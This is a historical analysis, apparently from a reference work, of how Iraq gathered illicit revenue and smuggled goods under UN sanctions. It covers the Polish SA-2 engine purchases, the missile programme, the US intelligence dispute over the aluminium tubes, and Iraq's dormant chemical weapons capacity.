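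The kickback estimate is a bigger problem because the Iraq Survey Group had no Iraqi figures to base it on. It assumed that kickbacks averaged 10 per cent from late 2000 onwards, although it suspected that Iraq had been taking some since the programme began. A US Senate subcommittee later put Iraq's total illicit earnings at $21.3 billion, according to the news report *Panel Pegs Illicit Iraq Earnings at $21.3 Billion*. That total included $4.4 billion in kickbacks and $2.1 billion from a fraud in which suppliers sent substandard goods.

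In another respect the ISG's total is too high, at least as a measure of what Saddam could spend freely. Jordan paid almost entirely in trade credit. The estimate for the early 1990s also includes $1 billion of imports that Iraq obtained by going into debt to Jordan, although borrowing is not normally counted as income. The $10.9 billion is probably best read as a rough measure of Iraq's buying power outside UN control, and it may be well below the true figure.

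### How much the money mattered

Iraq earned most of its illicit income late in the sanctions period. The ISG's estimates for Jordan and for private sales imply that this income was only about $270 million in 1996. From the start of 2000 until the invasion, the protocols, kickbacks and surcharges brought in about $6.6 billion, or roughly $2 billion a year.

Much of the new money went to the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), the state body that ran Iraq's weapons industries and much of its illicit procurement. Its budget grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the head of the MIC, said Saddam also built palaces and mosques on a large scale in the late 1990s, employing 7,000 construction workers.

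Iraq did not spend all the money it had. The Iraq Survey Group reported that about $2 billion of illicit money was thought to remain in foreign bank accounts after the war, and SOMO's records list a single trade account in Syria holding $790 million. On 19 March 2003, Saddam's son Qusay and about 50 other people took another $1 billion from the central bank in Baghdad in boxes of banknotes.

A shortage of money therefore can't explain why Iraq had no banned weapons programmes in 2003. It may explain more about the early 1990s. From 1993 the central bank held almost no foreign currency, and annual output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to about $495 by 1995. Limits on revenue seem to have been a serious restraint until Oil-for-Food began, but a weak one within a few years.

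Iraq's oil exports under the UN programme earned more than $64 billion. The ISG's figures for kickbacks and surcharges equal less than 3 per cent of that, so they don't show that the UN's escrow account for legal oil revenue failed. Iraq got far more illicit income from oil sold outside the programme. But the programme also helped Saddam indirectly by paying for food and medicine, which left him freer to spend his illicit income on arms.

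Foreign governments knew about much of the illicit trade at the time, and four had signed the protocols. Oil traders and the press discussed the surcharges openly. In the spring of 2002 the audit office of the US Congress, the GAO (2002), estimated that Iraq had earned more than $6 billion from oil smuggling between 1997 and 2001 and reported that Iraq was using the money to buy prohibited goods.

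From October 2001, the United States and Britain acted against the surcharges by pushing up the official oil price until buyers had little profit left to share. SOMO sent its last surcharge invoice in September 2002. But the surcharges were the smallest of the four sources. Ending the protocols would have meant confronting several governments, including Turkey, a NATO ally.

Iraq also used its legal oil to win friends. It gave politicians, officials and companies vouchers to buy oil, which they could resell at a profit of 10 to 35 cents a barrel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hussein Made $11 Billion Off Illicit Oil Sales, CIA Reports*, US companies and individuals made at least $30 million from the vouchers, and Duelfer said US law prevented him from naming the companies in his report.

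### Buying rocket engines from Polish scrap yards

One of Iraq's most important illicit purchases was a supply of rocket engines from Poland. The engines came from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile also known as the Volga. Iraq wanted them for the Al Samud II, a ballistic missile it was developing at the state company Al-Karamah.

A purchase by the MIC usually began when one of its factories issued a tender. For specialised goods, the MIC sent the tender only to selected firms, through their agents in Iraq and Jordan. A committee of seven chose a bid, and the factory then passed the contract to one of the MIC's trading companies, which made the purchase.

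The largest of these was Al-Basha'ir, which the MIC had set up in 1991. It bought and sold food, building materials and generators, partly as cover for its arms purchases, and many of its staff were officers of the Iraqi Intelligence Service. It handled 54 per cent of the MIC's purchases under the Syrian protocol. Huwaysh later created two smaller companies to compete with it. One of them, Al-Mafakher, had six employees and a reputation for inefficiency.

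The MIC bought the engines through its other small company, ARMOS, a joint venture it had set up with a Russian general in 1998. The Iraq Survey Group found that ARMOS bought them from Ewex, a front company in Poland that Iraqi intelligence supported. Amir al-Tikriti, a relative of Saddam who had gone to Poland in 2000 to work on a doctorate in mathematics, was one of Ewex's founders.

Ewex hired scrap dealers and other middlemen to collect engines from decommissioned missiles in yards run by the Polish military property agency. Iraq signed four contracts for such engines between January 2001 and August 2002. One was for 96 engines at a total of $1,263,360, or $13,160 each. Payments for two other batches, of 38 and 61 engines, match that unit price exactly.

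Officials from the MIC, the intelligence service and Al-Karamah also met to discuss how to conceal the deal from the UN, and an intelligence officer took charge of the papers. In other purchases, Al-Basha'ir prepared one set of documents for the real goods and another for something harmless, listing spare tank parts as air conditioning systems. Under an agreement reached in 1999, Syria changed shipping documents to make military equipment look civilian. It also altered the certificates that identify who will use the goods, naming the Syrian defence ministry.

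The engines travelled to Iraq by roundabout routes, which took so long that al-Tikriti asked for more time to deliver them. One shipment of 32 engines and 750 related items arrived at the Syrian port of Tartus in 2002, and Al-Karamah moved it to Baghdad. The MIC arranged for some engines to go through Jordan in case somebody intercepted the shipments to Syria.

Iraq paid for at least some of the engines in instalments through the Jordan National Bank, where SOMO kept cash from the protocols, the surcharges and private oil sales. For many other purchases it used the credit it had built up in Syria. Banks usually credited the supplier or middleman with the price but held the money until the goods arrived. Middlemen also took a share. SES International, a Syrian firm owned by President Bashar al-Assad's cousin and head of security, charged 10 per cent of the contract price to bring in goods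 from Belarus.

Many of the Polish engines arrived damaged. Iraqi officials exchanged letters about late deliveries and compensation, but the MIC eventually authorised full payment, in one case on the understanding that Ewex would make up for the damage in later contracts. Iraq could not take its supplier to court. The ISG thought Iraq had received about 280 engines from Poland by the time Polish authorities arrested Ewex officials in 2003.

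The embargo made this purchase harder. Iraq had to send a mathematics student to look for second-hand engines in scrap yards, wait while they travelled by an indirect route, and accept that some would be broken. But Iraq still got the engines for very little money. At the same price each, 380 engines would have cost about $5 million, or 1 per cent of the MIC's 2003 budget.

### What the smugglers could deliver

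Duelfer's remark that prohibited goods were entering Iraq with "virtually no problem" fits the engines reasonably well, and it also fits many smaller items. In 2001, Iraqi intelligence bought 20 accelerometers and between 10 and 20 gyroscopes, which are used to guide missiles, from a Chinese firm. More than 30 containers of South Korean fibre-optic equipment for military communications entered through Syria and Lebanon. Belarus sold Iraq radar technology, guidance equipment and parts for tanks and aircraft. The Iraq Survey Group traced nearly $114 million in Iraqi payments to Belarusian suppliers.

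An Indian company, NEC Engineering, sold Iraq parts and also designed and built a plant there to make ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen in solid rocket fuel and makes up more than half of the fuel's weight. The Indian government began investigating NEC in 2001 and impounded the passports of the company's representatives. NEC kept selling to Iraq, and in August 2002 it was considering using another name on its Iraqi contracts.

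Complete weapon systems were much harder to get. Iraq signed contracts for the S-300, an advanced air-defence system, and Belarus began training Iraqi officers to use it, but the suppliers never found a way to deliver one without other governments noticing. In 1999 a North Korean company discussed supplying the technology for missiles with a range of 1,300 kilometres, and by mid-2001 Iraq had signed about $10 million of military contracts with North Korean firms. The ISG found no evidence that North Korea delivered any long-range missiles. North Korea later backed away even from an agreement to supply guidance parts and test equipment for short-range missiles.

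In January 2003 Al-Basha'ir complained to the head of the MIC that Russian firms had not completed deliveries under four contracts signed in December 2001. Iraq also negotiated to buy several hundred engines for tanks and armoured vehicles from a Taiwanese arms broker, but the ISG found no sign that they arrived.

These cases suggest that Duelfer's remark was truer of components than of whole weapons. A rocket engine can be shipped in a falsely labelled container, but an air-defence system includes large vehicles and radars that satellites can see. Sellers also had more to lose if they were caught supplying a complete missile. Iraq had the money and the Syrian border was open, so whatever effect the embargo still had may have come mostly from this fear of exposure. The pattern is tentative because the captured papers often record what Iraq ordered, not what it received.

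The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq used this network to buy large amounts of precursors, the chemicals used to make chemical weapons.

### Missiles above and below the limit

The ceasefire terms banned only ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, so Iraq could legally employ missile engineers, run missile factories and test engines. Importing engines was still illegal because the embargo covered all military goods, whatever the range of the missile.

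The Iraq Survey Group thought that allowing Iraq missiles with ranges of up to 150 kilometres had put it in a position to develop a breakout capability, meaning the ability to start making weapons within a known time of deciding to, using existing equipment and skills. Short-range and long-range missiles need many of the same skills and much of the same equipment, so a team that can build a reliable 140-kilometre missile is well on the way to building a 300-kilometre one. Iraq's nuclear scientists had no comparable legal programme, and their expertise decayed.

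Until 1998 Iraq worked on missiles while UN inspectors monitored it. After they left, it worked faster, bought more abroad, and authorised its engineers to design missiles that would exceed the UN range limit. It began developing the Al Samud II in 2001, and by 2002 it had supplied its army with that missile and a solid-fuel one, the Al Fat'h. Russian engineers reviewed the Al Samud II's design and helped develop it.

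The Al Samud II could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq gave details of the missile in its declaration to the UN in December 2002, shortly after the inspectors returned. In February 2003 the UN convened a panel of experts to examine it, and UNMOVIC then ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq began destroying the missiles in early March but had not finished when the inspectors left later that month.

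About three months after returning to Iraq, the inspectors stopped a missile that Iraq had developed while they were away. This supports the case for inspections, but it is an imperfect test of them because Iraq had itself declared the missile and the dispute was about its range. Import controls had failed to keep out the engines, but a finished missile is much harder to hide than parts are, because Iraq had to test and store it.

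Iraq designed three ballistic missiles and a cruise missile with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. None reached production, and only one reportedly got past the design stage. Iraq had also built a new test stand for liquid-fuel engines. With some modification, the stand could have held engines more powerful than the Al Samud II's. For large solid-fuel motors, Iraq had built or repaired production equipment, including a casting pit and a big propellant mixer.

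Iraq imported at least 380 SA-2 engines in all, from Poland and possibly from Russia or Belarus, which was more than it seemed to need for the Al Samud II in the near future. The ISG suggested that the extra engines could have gone into longer-range missiles, which would have used several in a cluster. It concluded that Saddam clearly intended to rebuild a long-range missile force, potentially to carry chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

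The first part of this conclusion is among the best supported in the Duelfer report. The ISG's case about Saddam's other plans rests largely on what his subordinates thought he wanted, but for missiles it also had designs, buildings and imported hardware. The engines are weaker evidence than they look, because a buyer who gets engines from scrap yards and finds many of them damaged has good reason to order more than he needs. The ISG also found no evidence that Iraq had fitted any of the Polish engines to an active missile.

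The claim about what the missiles would have carried is more speculative. Saddam believed that firing missiles with conventional explosives at Tehran in the 1980s had broken Iran's will to fight, and he could have wanted long-range missiles for the same purpose again.

Iraq was evidently willing to break the UN's rules on missiles while it was not rebuilding its other banned programmes. Its legal work on short-range missiles gave it cover, and a missile that somewhat exceeded the range limit was probably easier to explain than newly made nerve agent. The missile violations make it hard to argue that Saddam had simply become law-abiding, or that the embargo had left him unable to act.

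### Purchases that may have been legal

The engines were military goods, so importing them clearly broke the embargo. It is often impossible to tell whether imports of dual-use goods did too. The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions*, Annex I of the finance chapter, lists purchases and attempted purchases that might have helped Iraq make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It groups most of them by the supplier's country, under headings such as "Possible Breaches of UN Sanctions by German Companies".

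The ISG said it could not determine whether the listed transactions had broken sanctions, because it often lacked full technical specifications for the goods and did not know which sales the UN had approved. It also said that investigating such breaches was outside its scope.

Several of the entries record only that an Iraqi firm asked for a price or that a foreign company made an offer, with no evidence that the goods were delivered. *Regime Finance and Procurement* warns that, across the whole chapter, the Iraqi documents and detainees' statements often do not confirm that a deal went through, and that some foreign suppliers may not have known they were breaking the rules.

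Annex I is therefore useful as a guide to what Iraq was interested in buying, but not as a count of violations. It also can't show how well the controls on dual-use goods worked, because it doesn't separate sales the UN examined and approved from sales it never heard about. Checking the list against the UN's files on approved contracts would probably have settled many of the entries.

At least one entry in the report by the Iraq Survey Group (2004) was wrong. It suggested that a Danish company, Niro Atomizer, might have broken sanctions by supplying Iraq with industrial drying equipment. The March 2005 edition leaves the entry out because the company had supplied the equipment before sanctions were imposed.

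## The aluminium tubes and the nuclear programme

Iraq went on developing missiles under sanctions, but its nuclear programme stopped. At the start of 1991 the programme had several thousand staff and was producing micrograms of enriched uranium, which has a raised share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Its engineers had one centrifuge running on a test stand and were working on a first weapon design. Coalition aircraft then bombed most of the main plants, and the IAEA destroyed or removed much of what survived. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it, and it gives its grounds in *Nuclear*, a chapter of the Duelfer report.

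The ISG judged that to produce material for weapons, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuge manufacturing, build thousands of machines and make tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. Jamal Jafar, who had designed one of the pre-1991 centrifuges, did not believe Iraq could do this in 2002. Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge programme, credited its early progress to himself and three others. Two of the four had fled the country years before.

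Iraq would also have needed more uranium, or a way of processing what it had. A prewar report that Niger planned to send it 500 tons was based on forged documents, according to *Case Study*, a chapter by the presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence on Iraq. The ISG found only one offer of uranium after 1991. In May 2001 a Ugandan businessman approached the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi. The embassy told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials and explained the sanctions. One embassy's letter is weak evidence of national policy. But Iraq refused this offer itself, so a denial of supply cannot explain why the sale fell through. Fear of being caught, or hope of having sanctions lifted, explains it better.

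### Purchases and people that could have helped a restart

Some of Iraq's later purchases would have been useful to a new centrifuge programme. In 2000 and 2001 it signed contracts with a Romanian and a Belarusian company for equipment to make magnets, which some centrifuges use in their bearings. Iraqi officials said that the magnets were for a missile and for field telephones. Finished magnets would have been cheaper, but the officials said they wanted the experience of making them. The Iraq Survey Group could not refute their explanation, and neither company completed its contract.

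Iraq was also repairing a machine for winding carbon fibre, the material used in its best pre-1991 centrifuge rotors. Several officials told the ISG that the machine could make nothing narrower than 500 mm, so it suited the Al Fat'h missile but not a rotor about 145 mm across. Sanctions were more clearly effective against the centrifuge team's 1990 effort to import a winding machine and a large quantity of carbon fibre, neither of which reached Iraq.

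Obeidi had kept a complete set of workable centrifuge blueprints and some components hidden at his home, and handed them to American forces in mid-2003. Husayn Kamil had reportedly approved this in 1991 and Saddam's son Qusay had confirmed it in 1992, but nobody had contacted Obeidi about them since. Saddam's scientific adviser said any scientist who kept such things at home was acting alone. Another scientist had hidden papers and equipment from a different enrichment method, which uses magnets to separate isotopes. The blueprints could have saved years of design work, though Iraq would still have needed the factories and the people.

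From about 1999 Saddam took a growing interest in the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, where the nuclear weapons programme had begun. He raised its scientists' pay, forbade them to leave their posts and told its president to keep the nuclear scientists together. When the Atomic Energy Commission bought new machine tools, Huwaysh, the head of the MIC, suspected that the weapons programme was restarting, though he had no concrete evidence. A senior scientist told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had declared the tools to the UN. Employees who had chosen and installed them said they were cheap and liable to break.

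One item, a type of very fast electrical switch, probably did breach the UN's rules. Researchers working on a rail gun, an electromagnetic weapon intended for air defence, tested this type of switch, which can also help detonate a nuclear weapon. The Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that the switches were for nuclear work. It never resolved what had happened to some missing drawings of moulds for a bomb's explosive charges.

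These activities preserved some skills. They fit the ISG's view that Saddam hoped to resume the nuclear programme one day, but they would also fit if he had only wanted to keep his best engineers employed. Before the war, most American intelligence agencies gave more weight to Iraq's order for aluminium tubes than to these activities.

### What a centrifuge rotor needs

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride inside a tube called a rotor. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect towards the wall and leave the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches very little, so a plant has to connect thousands of them with pipes.

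A rotor separates the isotopes much better the faster it spins, and the strength of its wall limits the speed. For a thin tube:

stress in the wall = density × (wall speed)²

A good rotor material is strong for its weight. The alloy Iraq ordered, 7075-T6, has a density of about 2,810 kilograms per cubic metre. At a wall speed of 400 metres per second, the stress is about 450 million pascals, near the most this alloy can bear. Rotors made of carbon fibre or maraging steel, an especially strong steel, can spin faster. Iraq had switched to these materials in the late 1980s with help from German engineers.

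A rotor should also be thin-walled and well balanced. In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), David Albright, who had worked with the IAEA's Iraq inspectors in the 1990s, compared the tubes with the Zippe centrifuge, a Soviet design of the 1950s. Zippe's aluminium rotors had walls between about 0.3 and 1 mm thick. A rotor of this type 81 mm across would have to be less than about 400 mm long, because a longer one needs a flexible joint to pass safely through the speeds at which it bends. Iraq's tubes were 81 mm across, but they were 900 mm long with walls 3.3 mm thick. To make Zippe rotors, Iraq would have had to cut the tubes shorter and shave off more than two-thirds of the wall.

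Rocket makers use the same alloy because a rocket's body also has to be strong and light. The American Hydra 70 rocket, for example, has a 7075-T6 motor tube. Because of the centrifuge risk, UN resolutions barred Iraq from having aluminium tubes above a certain strength unless it imported them through the UN, used them for a permitted purpose and let inspectors monitor them. Iraq met none of these conditions, so the purchase was illegal whatever the tubes were for.

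### The seizure in Jordan

In 2000 the MIC asked a Baghdad trader, Ahmed al-Barak, to buy 60,000 tubes at about $15 each. Albright traced the order to a trading company in Jordan, then to an Australian dealer, Garry Cordukes, and finally to a factory in China. The Jordanian company belonged to Bashir Ibrahim, an Iraqi who had been involved with the MIC for 20 years. Cordukes said his company had found the request on an aluminium industry website. The dealers negotiated by ordinary telephone, email and fax.

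American intelligence agencies had learned of the order by March 2001. An Australian defence official asked Cordukes for a sample, and he brought one or two tubes back from China. On 26 May the factory shipped a first container of about 2,000 tubes from Hong Kong. A few days later the Chinese government asked the factory to stop making them. The factory's managers told Cordukes that the United States was prepared to use military force to stop the shipment reaching Jordan. In June the Jordanian authorities seized the container with CIA officers present.

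When Cordukes asked what the tubes were for, Ibrahim replied that a Canadian company would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. A letter from the company, signed by a Bob Abraham, gave more details. Albright telephoned Abraham in 2003 and found that he was talking to Ibrahim.

The false letter was good evidence of smuggling but did little to show what Iraq wanted the tubes for, because someone smuggling rocket parts had the same reason to lie as someone smuggling centrifuge parts.

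### The dispute in Washington

The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. Its leading analyst on the question, whom the press called Joe, had worked on the American centrifuge programme before it ended in 1985. In a document of 14 June 2001, quoted in Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, the CIA claimed that the tubes' dimensions matched the Zippe centrifuge. A Senate investigation later found that they matched none of Zippe's designs.

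In July Joe presented his case to the IAEA in Vienna. Experts from the US Department of Energy had already told him that his estimate of the rotor's mass left out the end caps and an internal baffle. With these parts, the rotor was too heavy to match the Zippe design he had chosen, so he assumed that Iraq would thin the wall from 3.3 mm to 1 mm. According to Albright, critics began to think that CIA analysts had designed a centrifuge around the tubes.

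The CIA's one serious argument was that a country under sanctions might build the centrifuge it could make rather than the best one. Aluminium-rotor centrifuges were out of date, but they were the only kind Iraq had ever built without extensive foreign help. Iraq's earlier aluminium machine, based on the work of the American physicist Jesse Beams, also had thick walls, like the tubes. But Iraq abandoned that machine in 1989 without ever putting uranium gas into it, and Beams never got his design to work beyond a pilot plant.

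The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's centrifuge expertise, agreed that Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but thought they were more likely meant for rockets. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor would do only a quarter or a fifth of the work of Iraq's pre-1991 carbon-fibre machine. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The tubes it wanted would have supplied 100,000 to 150,000, according to *Case Study*, and the department pointed out that no country trying to get the bomb had ever run that many.

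Each machine would also have needed bearings, end caps and a casing. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the department objected that Iraq should have been trying to buy hundreds of thousands of these parts, and that there was no sign it was doing so.

The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes. It was also the only agency to dissent when the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002 concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department agreed with that conclusion on other grounds, including the magnets and the efforts to keep the scientists together.

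The CIA's case was weakest on whether the tubes suited a rocket. The agency relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who judged it highly unlikely that the tubes were for rocket motors. But Iraq had declared an 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81, to inspectors in 1996, and it was made of the same alloy, 7075-T6 aluminium. In August 2001 the Energy Department published the dimensions of that rocket's tubes, and the tubes Iraq was ordering matched them exactly, including in wall thickness. The center's two main rocket analysts said they had not known the Nasser 81's dimensions. The center later conceded that light rockets typically use this alloy.

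Iraq had copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa. A CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but in early September 2002 the agency turned the idea down because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The agencies also argued about tests and prices. A CIA contractor spun one tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. After tests in January 2003, the agency claimed the tubes could withstand 90,000, a wall speed of about 380 metres per second. The Energy Department rejected that reading of the results. Even a clear result would have settled little, because all the agencies already accepted that the tubes could be made to work in centrifuges. Supporters of the centrifuge theory also thought Iraq was paying a suspiciously high price, up to $17.50 a tube, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for tubes made to less exacting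 standards.

### What the inspectors found

The IAEA's experts doubted the CIA's interpretation from the summer of 2001, because inspectors had seen thousands of identical tubes in Iraq. After the Gulf War, Iraq declared 160,000 of them, which it had bought in the 1980s for rockets. By 1998 it had about 50,000 left. Iraq had stored many of these outdoors without a protective coating, and they were badly corroded.

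When the inspectors returned in late 2002, they collected design documents, purchase records and minutes of committee meetings, some of them during unannounced visits. Albright reports that Iraq had restarted production of the rocket with old tubes it could salvage. By the end of 2002 it had finished about 13,000 rockets and had only about 7,000 good tubes left. That was less than a year's supply, so Iraq needed more tubes to keep making rockets.

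On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that successive batches of tubes showed "a progression to higher and higher levels of specification". He asked why anyone would take such trouble with a rocket that would soon blow itself to pieces. The IAEA found five versions of the order, and the requirements had not risen steadily. Al-Barak's order allowed only a tenth as much variation in wall thickness as the 1980s order. Later orders, placed through an Indian company's branch in Dubai, allowed a fifth as much.

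ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. Centrifuge specialists from four countries had advised the agency that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes in centrifuges.

### The committee that tightened the specifications

The Iraq Survey Group reached the same conclusion about the tubes and looked further into why Iraq had wanted them made so precisely. In 2000 Huwaysh set up a 17-member committee to improve the Nasser 81, which scattered about twice as widely as Iraq's 122 mm rockets. Several officials told the ISG that the committee blamed this partly on differences in mass between rockets. The lead design engineer said that the committee limited variation in the rocket body's mass to 30 grams either way, and that the new limits on the tube's diameters followed from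 this. Earlier drawings had allowed the outer diameter to be up to 0.2 mm above or below 81.0 mm. The committee required it to be between 80.9 and 81.0 mm.

The engineer's account is possible to check with some arithmetic, which is this reference's own and not the ISG's. It treats the rocket body as a plain tube 868 mm long with a density of 2.81 grams per cubic centimetre:

mass = density × length × (π/4) × (outer diameter² − inner diameter²)

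A tube with an outer diameter of 81.0 mm and an inner diameter of 74.4 mm has a mass of about 1.96 kg. The Iraqi drawings give 1.83 kg, probably because the finished part had threads cut into it. Taking 0.1 mm off the outer diameter removes about 31 grams, and adding 0.1 mm to the inner diameter removes about 28 grams more. The heaviest and lightest tubes within the committee's limits therefore differ by about 60 grams, which matches the allowance of 30 grams either way.

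The older figures also fit, since their limits allow a difference of about 120 grams either way, and the Iraqi drawings allowed 100 grams in 1993 and 150 grams in 1997.

| Tube | Outer diameter (mm) | Inner diameter (mm) | Largest difference in mass (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Italian rocket | 81.0 +0.4/−0 | 74.4 +0.5/−0 | about 270 g |
| German tubes, late 1980s | 81.0 ±0.2 | 74.4 +0.1/−0.3 | about 240 g |
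| Committee's specification, 2000 | 81.0 +0/−0.1 | 74.4 +0.1/−0 | about 60 g |
| Iraqi-made tubes, 2003 | 81.0 +0.2/−0.1 | 74.4 +0.2/−0 | about 150 g |

The match makes the engineer's story more believable but can't prove it, because someone could have chosen the diameters first and calculated the mass from them. But such precise diameters would have been little use to a centrifuge builder, who would have had to machine the walls again to balance the rotor.

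Iraq's other unusual requirements had fairly ordinary explanations. Huwaysh had been angry to find corroded tubes at a factory in 1998, so the committee wanted the new ones coated and carefully packed. Centrifuge rotors don't need the coating, because bare aluminium resists uranium hexafluoride. The lead production engineer asked suppliers to keep the bore within 0.05 mm of centre, although a tolerance of 0.1 mm was reportedly enough for the rocket. He feared having to pay for tubes that failed the military's inspection. Another person from the rocket programme told the ISG that committee members had tightened some figures simply to look effective.

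### Evidence that fits less well

In mid-2002, after failing to import tubes, Iraq began to make its own. The process was slow and expensive, and the tubes were less precise than the ones it was trying to buy. By the calculation above, their mass could vary by about 150 grams, two and a half times what the committee had allowed. Workers stacked them or shipped them in ordinary wooden boxes, against the committee's advice. The rockets still passed their flight tests at the end of 2002, and the army approved the looser specification in January 2003. Iraq was still asking a Syrian company for tubes made to the higher standard when the war began.

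The rocket did not really need such precise tubes. The Iraq Survey Group attributed the tight specifications to bureaucratic momentum and fear of Huwaysh, who insisted on approving any change to the design. This is plausible, especially as only a few months passed between the flight tests and the invasion. But much of the evidence for it comes from the rocket engineers, who had an interest in blaming their boss.

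The committee's limits on the rocket's outer diameter differed from those in the original Italian design, although its chairman, Abd al-Baqi Rashid Shiya, said that one of its aims had been to return to that design. The Italian design allowed a diameter of 81.0 to 81.4 mm, while the committee set 81.0 mm as the maximum and allowed slightly smaller diameters. Iraq also told the IAEA in March 2003 that rockets made from the old German tubes met the committee's stricter limits, but an Iraqi quality-control document that the ISG captured gave looser figures for those tubes.

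Huwaysh's testimony was even harder to reconcile with everyone else's. He said that he asked Obeidi to look into the tubes after the seizure and heard in early 2002 that they could be used in centrifuges. He said he then ordered Baqi to find a metal that was not under nuclear controls. Baqi denied receiving this order, and Obeidi reportedly knew of no nuclear connection until months before the war. When the ISG showed Huwaysh a 2003 fax that still specified the prohibited alloy, he insisted it was a mistake.

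It is also odd that Iraq persisted with the 81 mm rocket, since Baqi and other engineers thought the 107 mm rocket was easier to make and had a bigger warhead. Baqi and Huwaysh said the army wanted 81 mm rockets because it already had the launchers.

In mid-2004 a foreign intelligence service reported that somebody had asked a supplier about tubes 84 mm across, which would not have fitted the rocket launchers. The ISG could not establish who had asked or why. Iraq already had 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminium shafts, 120 mm across. The ISG thought Iraq could have made centrifuge tubes wider than 84 mm from these shafts, but Iraq was using them to make rocket bodies.

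Iraqi officials in detention had good reason to deny any nuclear work, so their agreement that the tubes were for rockets is weaker evidence than it seems. Obeidi is a better witness because he had already handed over the hidden blueprints. He told the ISG that he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to redesign a centrifuge for a different rotor size. He told Albright that he would have stayed with proven designs and kept the purchases much more secret.

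The inconsistencies suggest that the rocket programme was badly run and that some witnesses lied or misremembered. None of the inconsistencies is evidence of a centrifuge, and the ISG found no sign that anyone in Iraq had designed one to use an 81 mm aluminium rotor.

### How a successful seizure became evidence of a bomb

The controls on the tubes worked well, and their effect was to hold back an artillery rocket. After the seizure, Iraq's agents tried suppliers in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey and got no tubes. The smuggling network that brought in hundreds of missile engines also failed to deliver them, possibly because few factories can make such tubes and because Iraq's agents advertised for them openly.

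Some CIA officials, however, saw the shipment as the first physical proof of an Iraqi centrifuge programme. The tubes were controlled because they could help to make centrifuges, so their suitability for that use was little evidence of what Iraq meant to do with them. The order was evidence for rockets because Iraq was more likely to place it if it was making rockets than if it was making centrifuges. A rocket programme that was running out of tubes would order exactly this alloy in exactly this size. A centrifuge programme would probably have ordered thinner, wider tubes, along with many other parts.

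The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the Senate Intelligence Committee similarly concluded in 2004 that the information available to the intelligence agencies had indicated the tubes were for rockets. But in September 2002, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said on television that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs".

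The successful seizure also made the mistake harder to admit. One expert told Albright that the officials behind it would have looked foolish for going to such lengths to stop parts for short-range rockets. China and Jordan might have asked awkward questions. *Case Study* describes the nuclear theory as one that "almost could not be disproved". When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story and took it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose.

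After the invasion the CIA needed a centrifuge expert to interview Obeidi and judge whether he was telling the truth, and according to Albright it apparently sent Joe.

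## Chemical weapons: precursor imports and spare industrial capacity

Most of what a chemical weapons programme needs is hard to single out on a control list, because the same reactors, pumps and tanks make pesticides, medicines and cleaning products. West German businesses supervised construction of Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, in the early 1980s under the cover of pesticide production. One of them, Karl Kolb, called its work there "general multi-purpose pilot plants". The Iraq Survey Group reported that after the war with Iran ended, Iraq stopped making chemical agents for a time and used the complex to produce shampoo and disinfectant.

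Iraq could make sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, from basic industrial chemicals it already had, but nerve agents such as sarin and VX depend on particular phosphorus compounds that its ordinary industry did not produce. The regime had recognised this weakness by the mid-1980s, when it began building three plants near Fallujah to make its own precursors. By 1994, bombing and UN destruction teams had ended production at Al Muthanna and eliminated Iraq's supply of precursors. After that, import controls had a reasonable chance of stopping Iraq from making nerve agents but little chance of stopping it from making mustard.

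### What the investigators found in the factories

The ISG found no credible sign of production after 1991 and no plant set up to produce agents or their key precursors. It focused on four sites where it suspected work with phosphorus. The fertiliser plant at al-Qaim could not have made the necessary compounds. The Tariq company, which had taken over the Fallujah plants and employed many former weapons scientists, was diluting and repackaging imported pesticides. A phosphorus plant at Qubaysah had never received any equipment. A munitions works held a lot of white phosphorus, apparently for illumination rounds, but the ISG thought this could have supplied precursor work only on a laboratory scale.

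About 200 scientists had worked on the old programme, some 60 of them in key roles. The ISG spoke to nearly 30 of the key scientists, and all of them denied doing any such work since 1991. These denials are weak evidence on their own, because Iraq had made false claims before. It had told the UN that three bombs filled with VX in 1988 were part of a storage trial, but the ISG found that Iraq had dropped them on Iran. However, Mahmud Bilal, a senior scientist from the old programme, estimated that 400 to 500 people would have had to know about a secret new one, and the ISG found no one who did.

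The Iraq Survey Group had documents showing that the network that smuggled in the missile engines also brought in laboratory equipment and chemicals with possible weapons uses. But it found no evidence that Iraq used the network to buy precursors in bulk, and no credible sign that Iraq tried to get large quantities of the phosphorus compounds for nerve agents.

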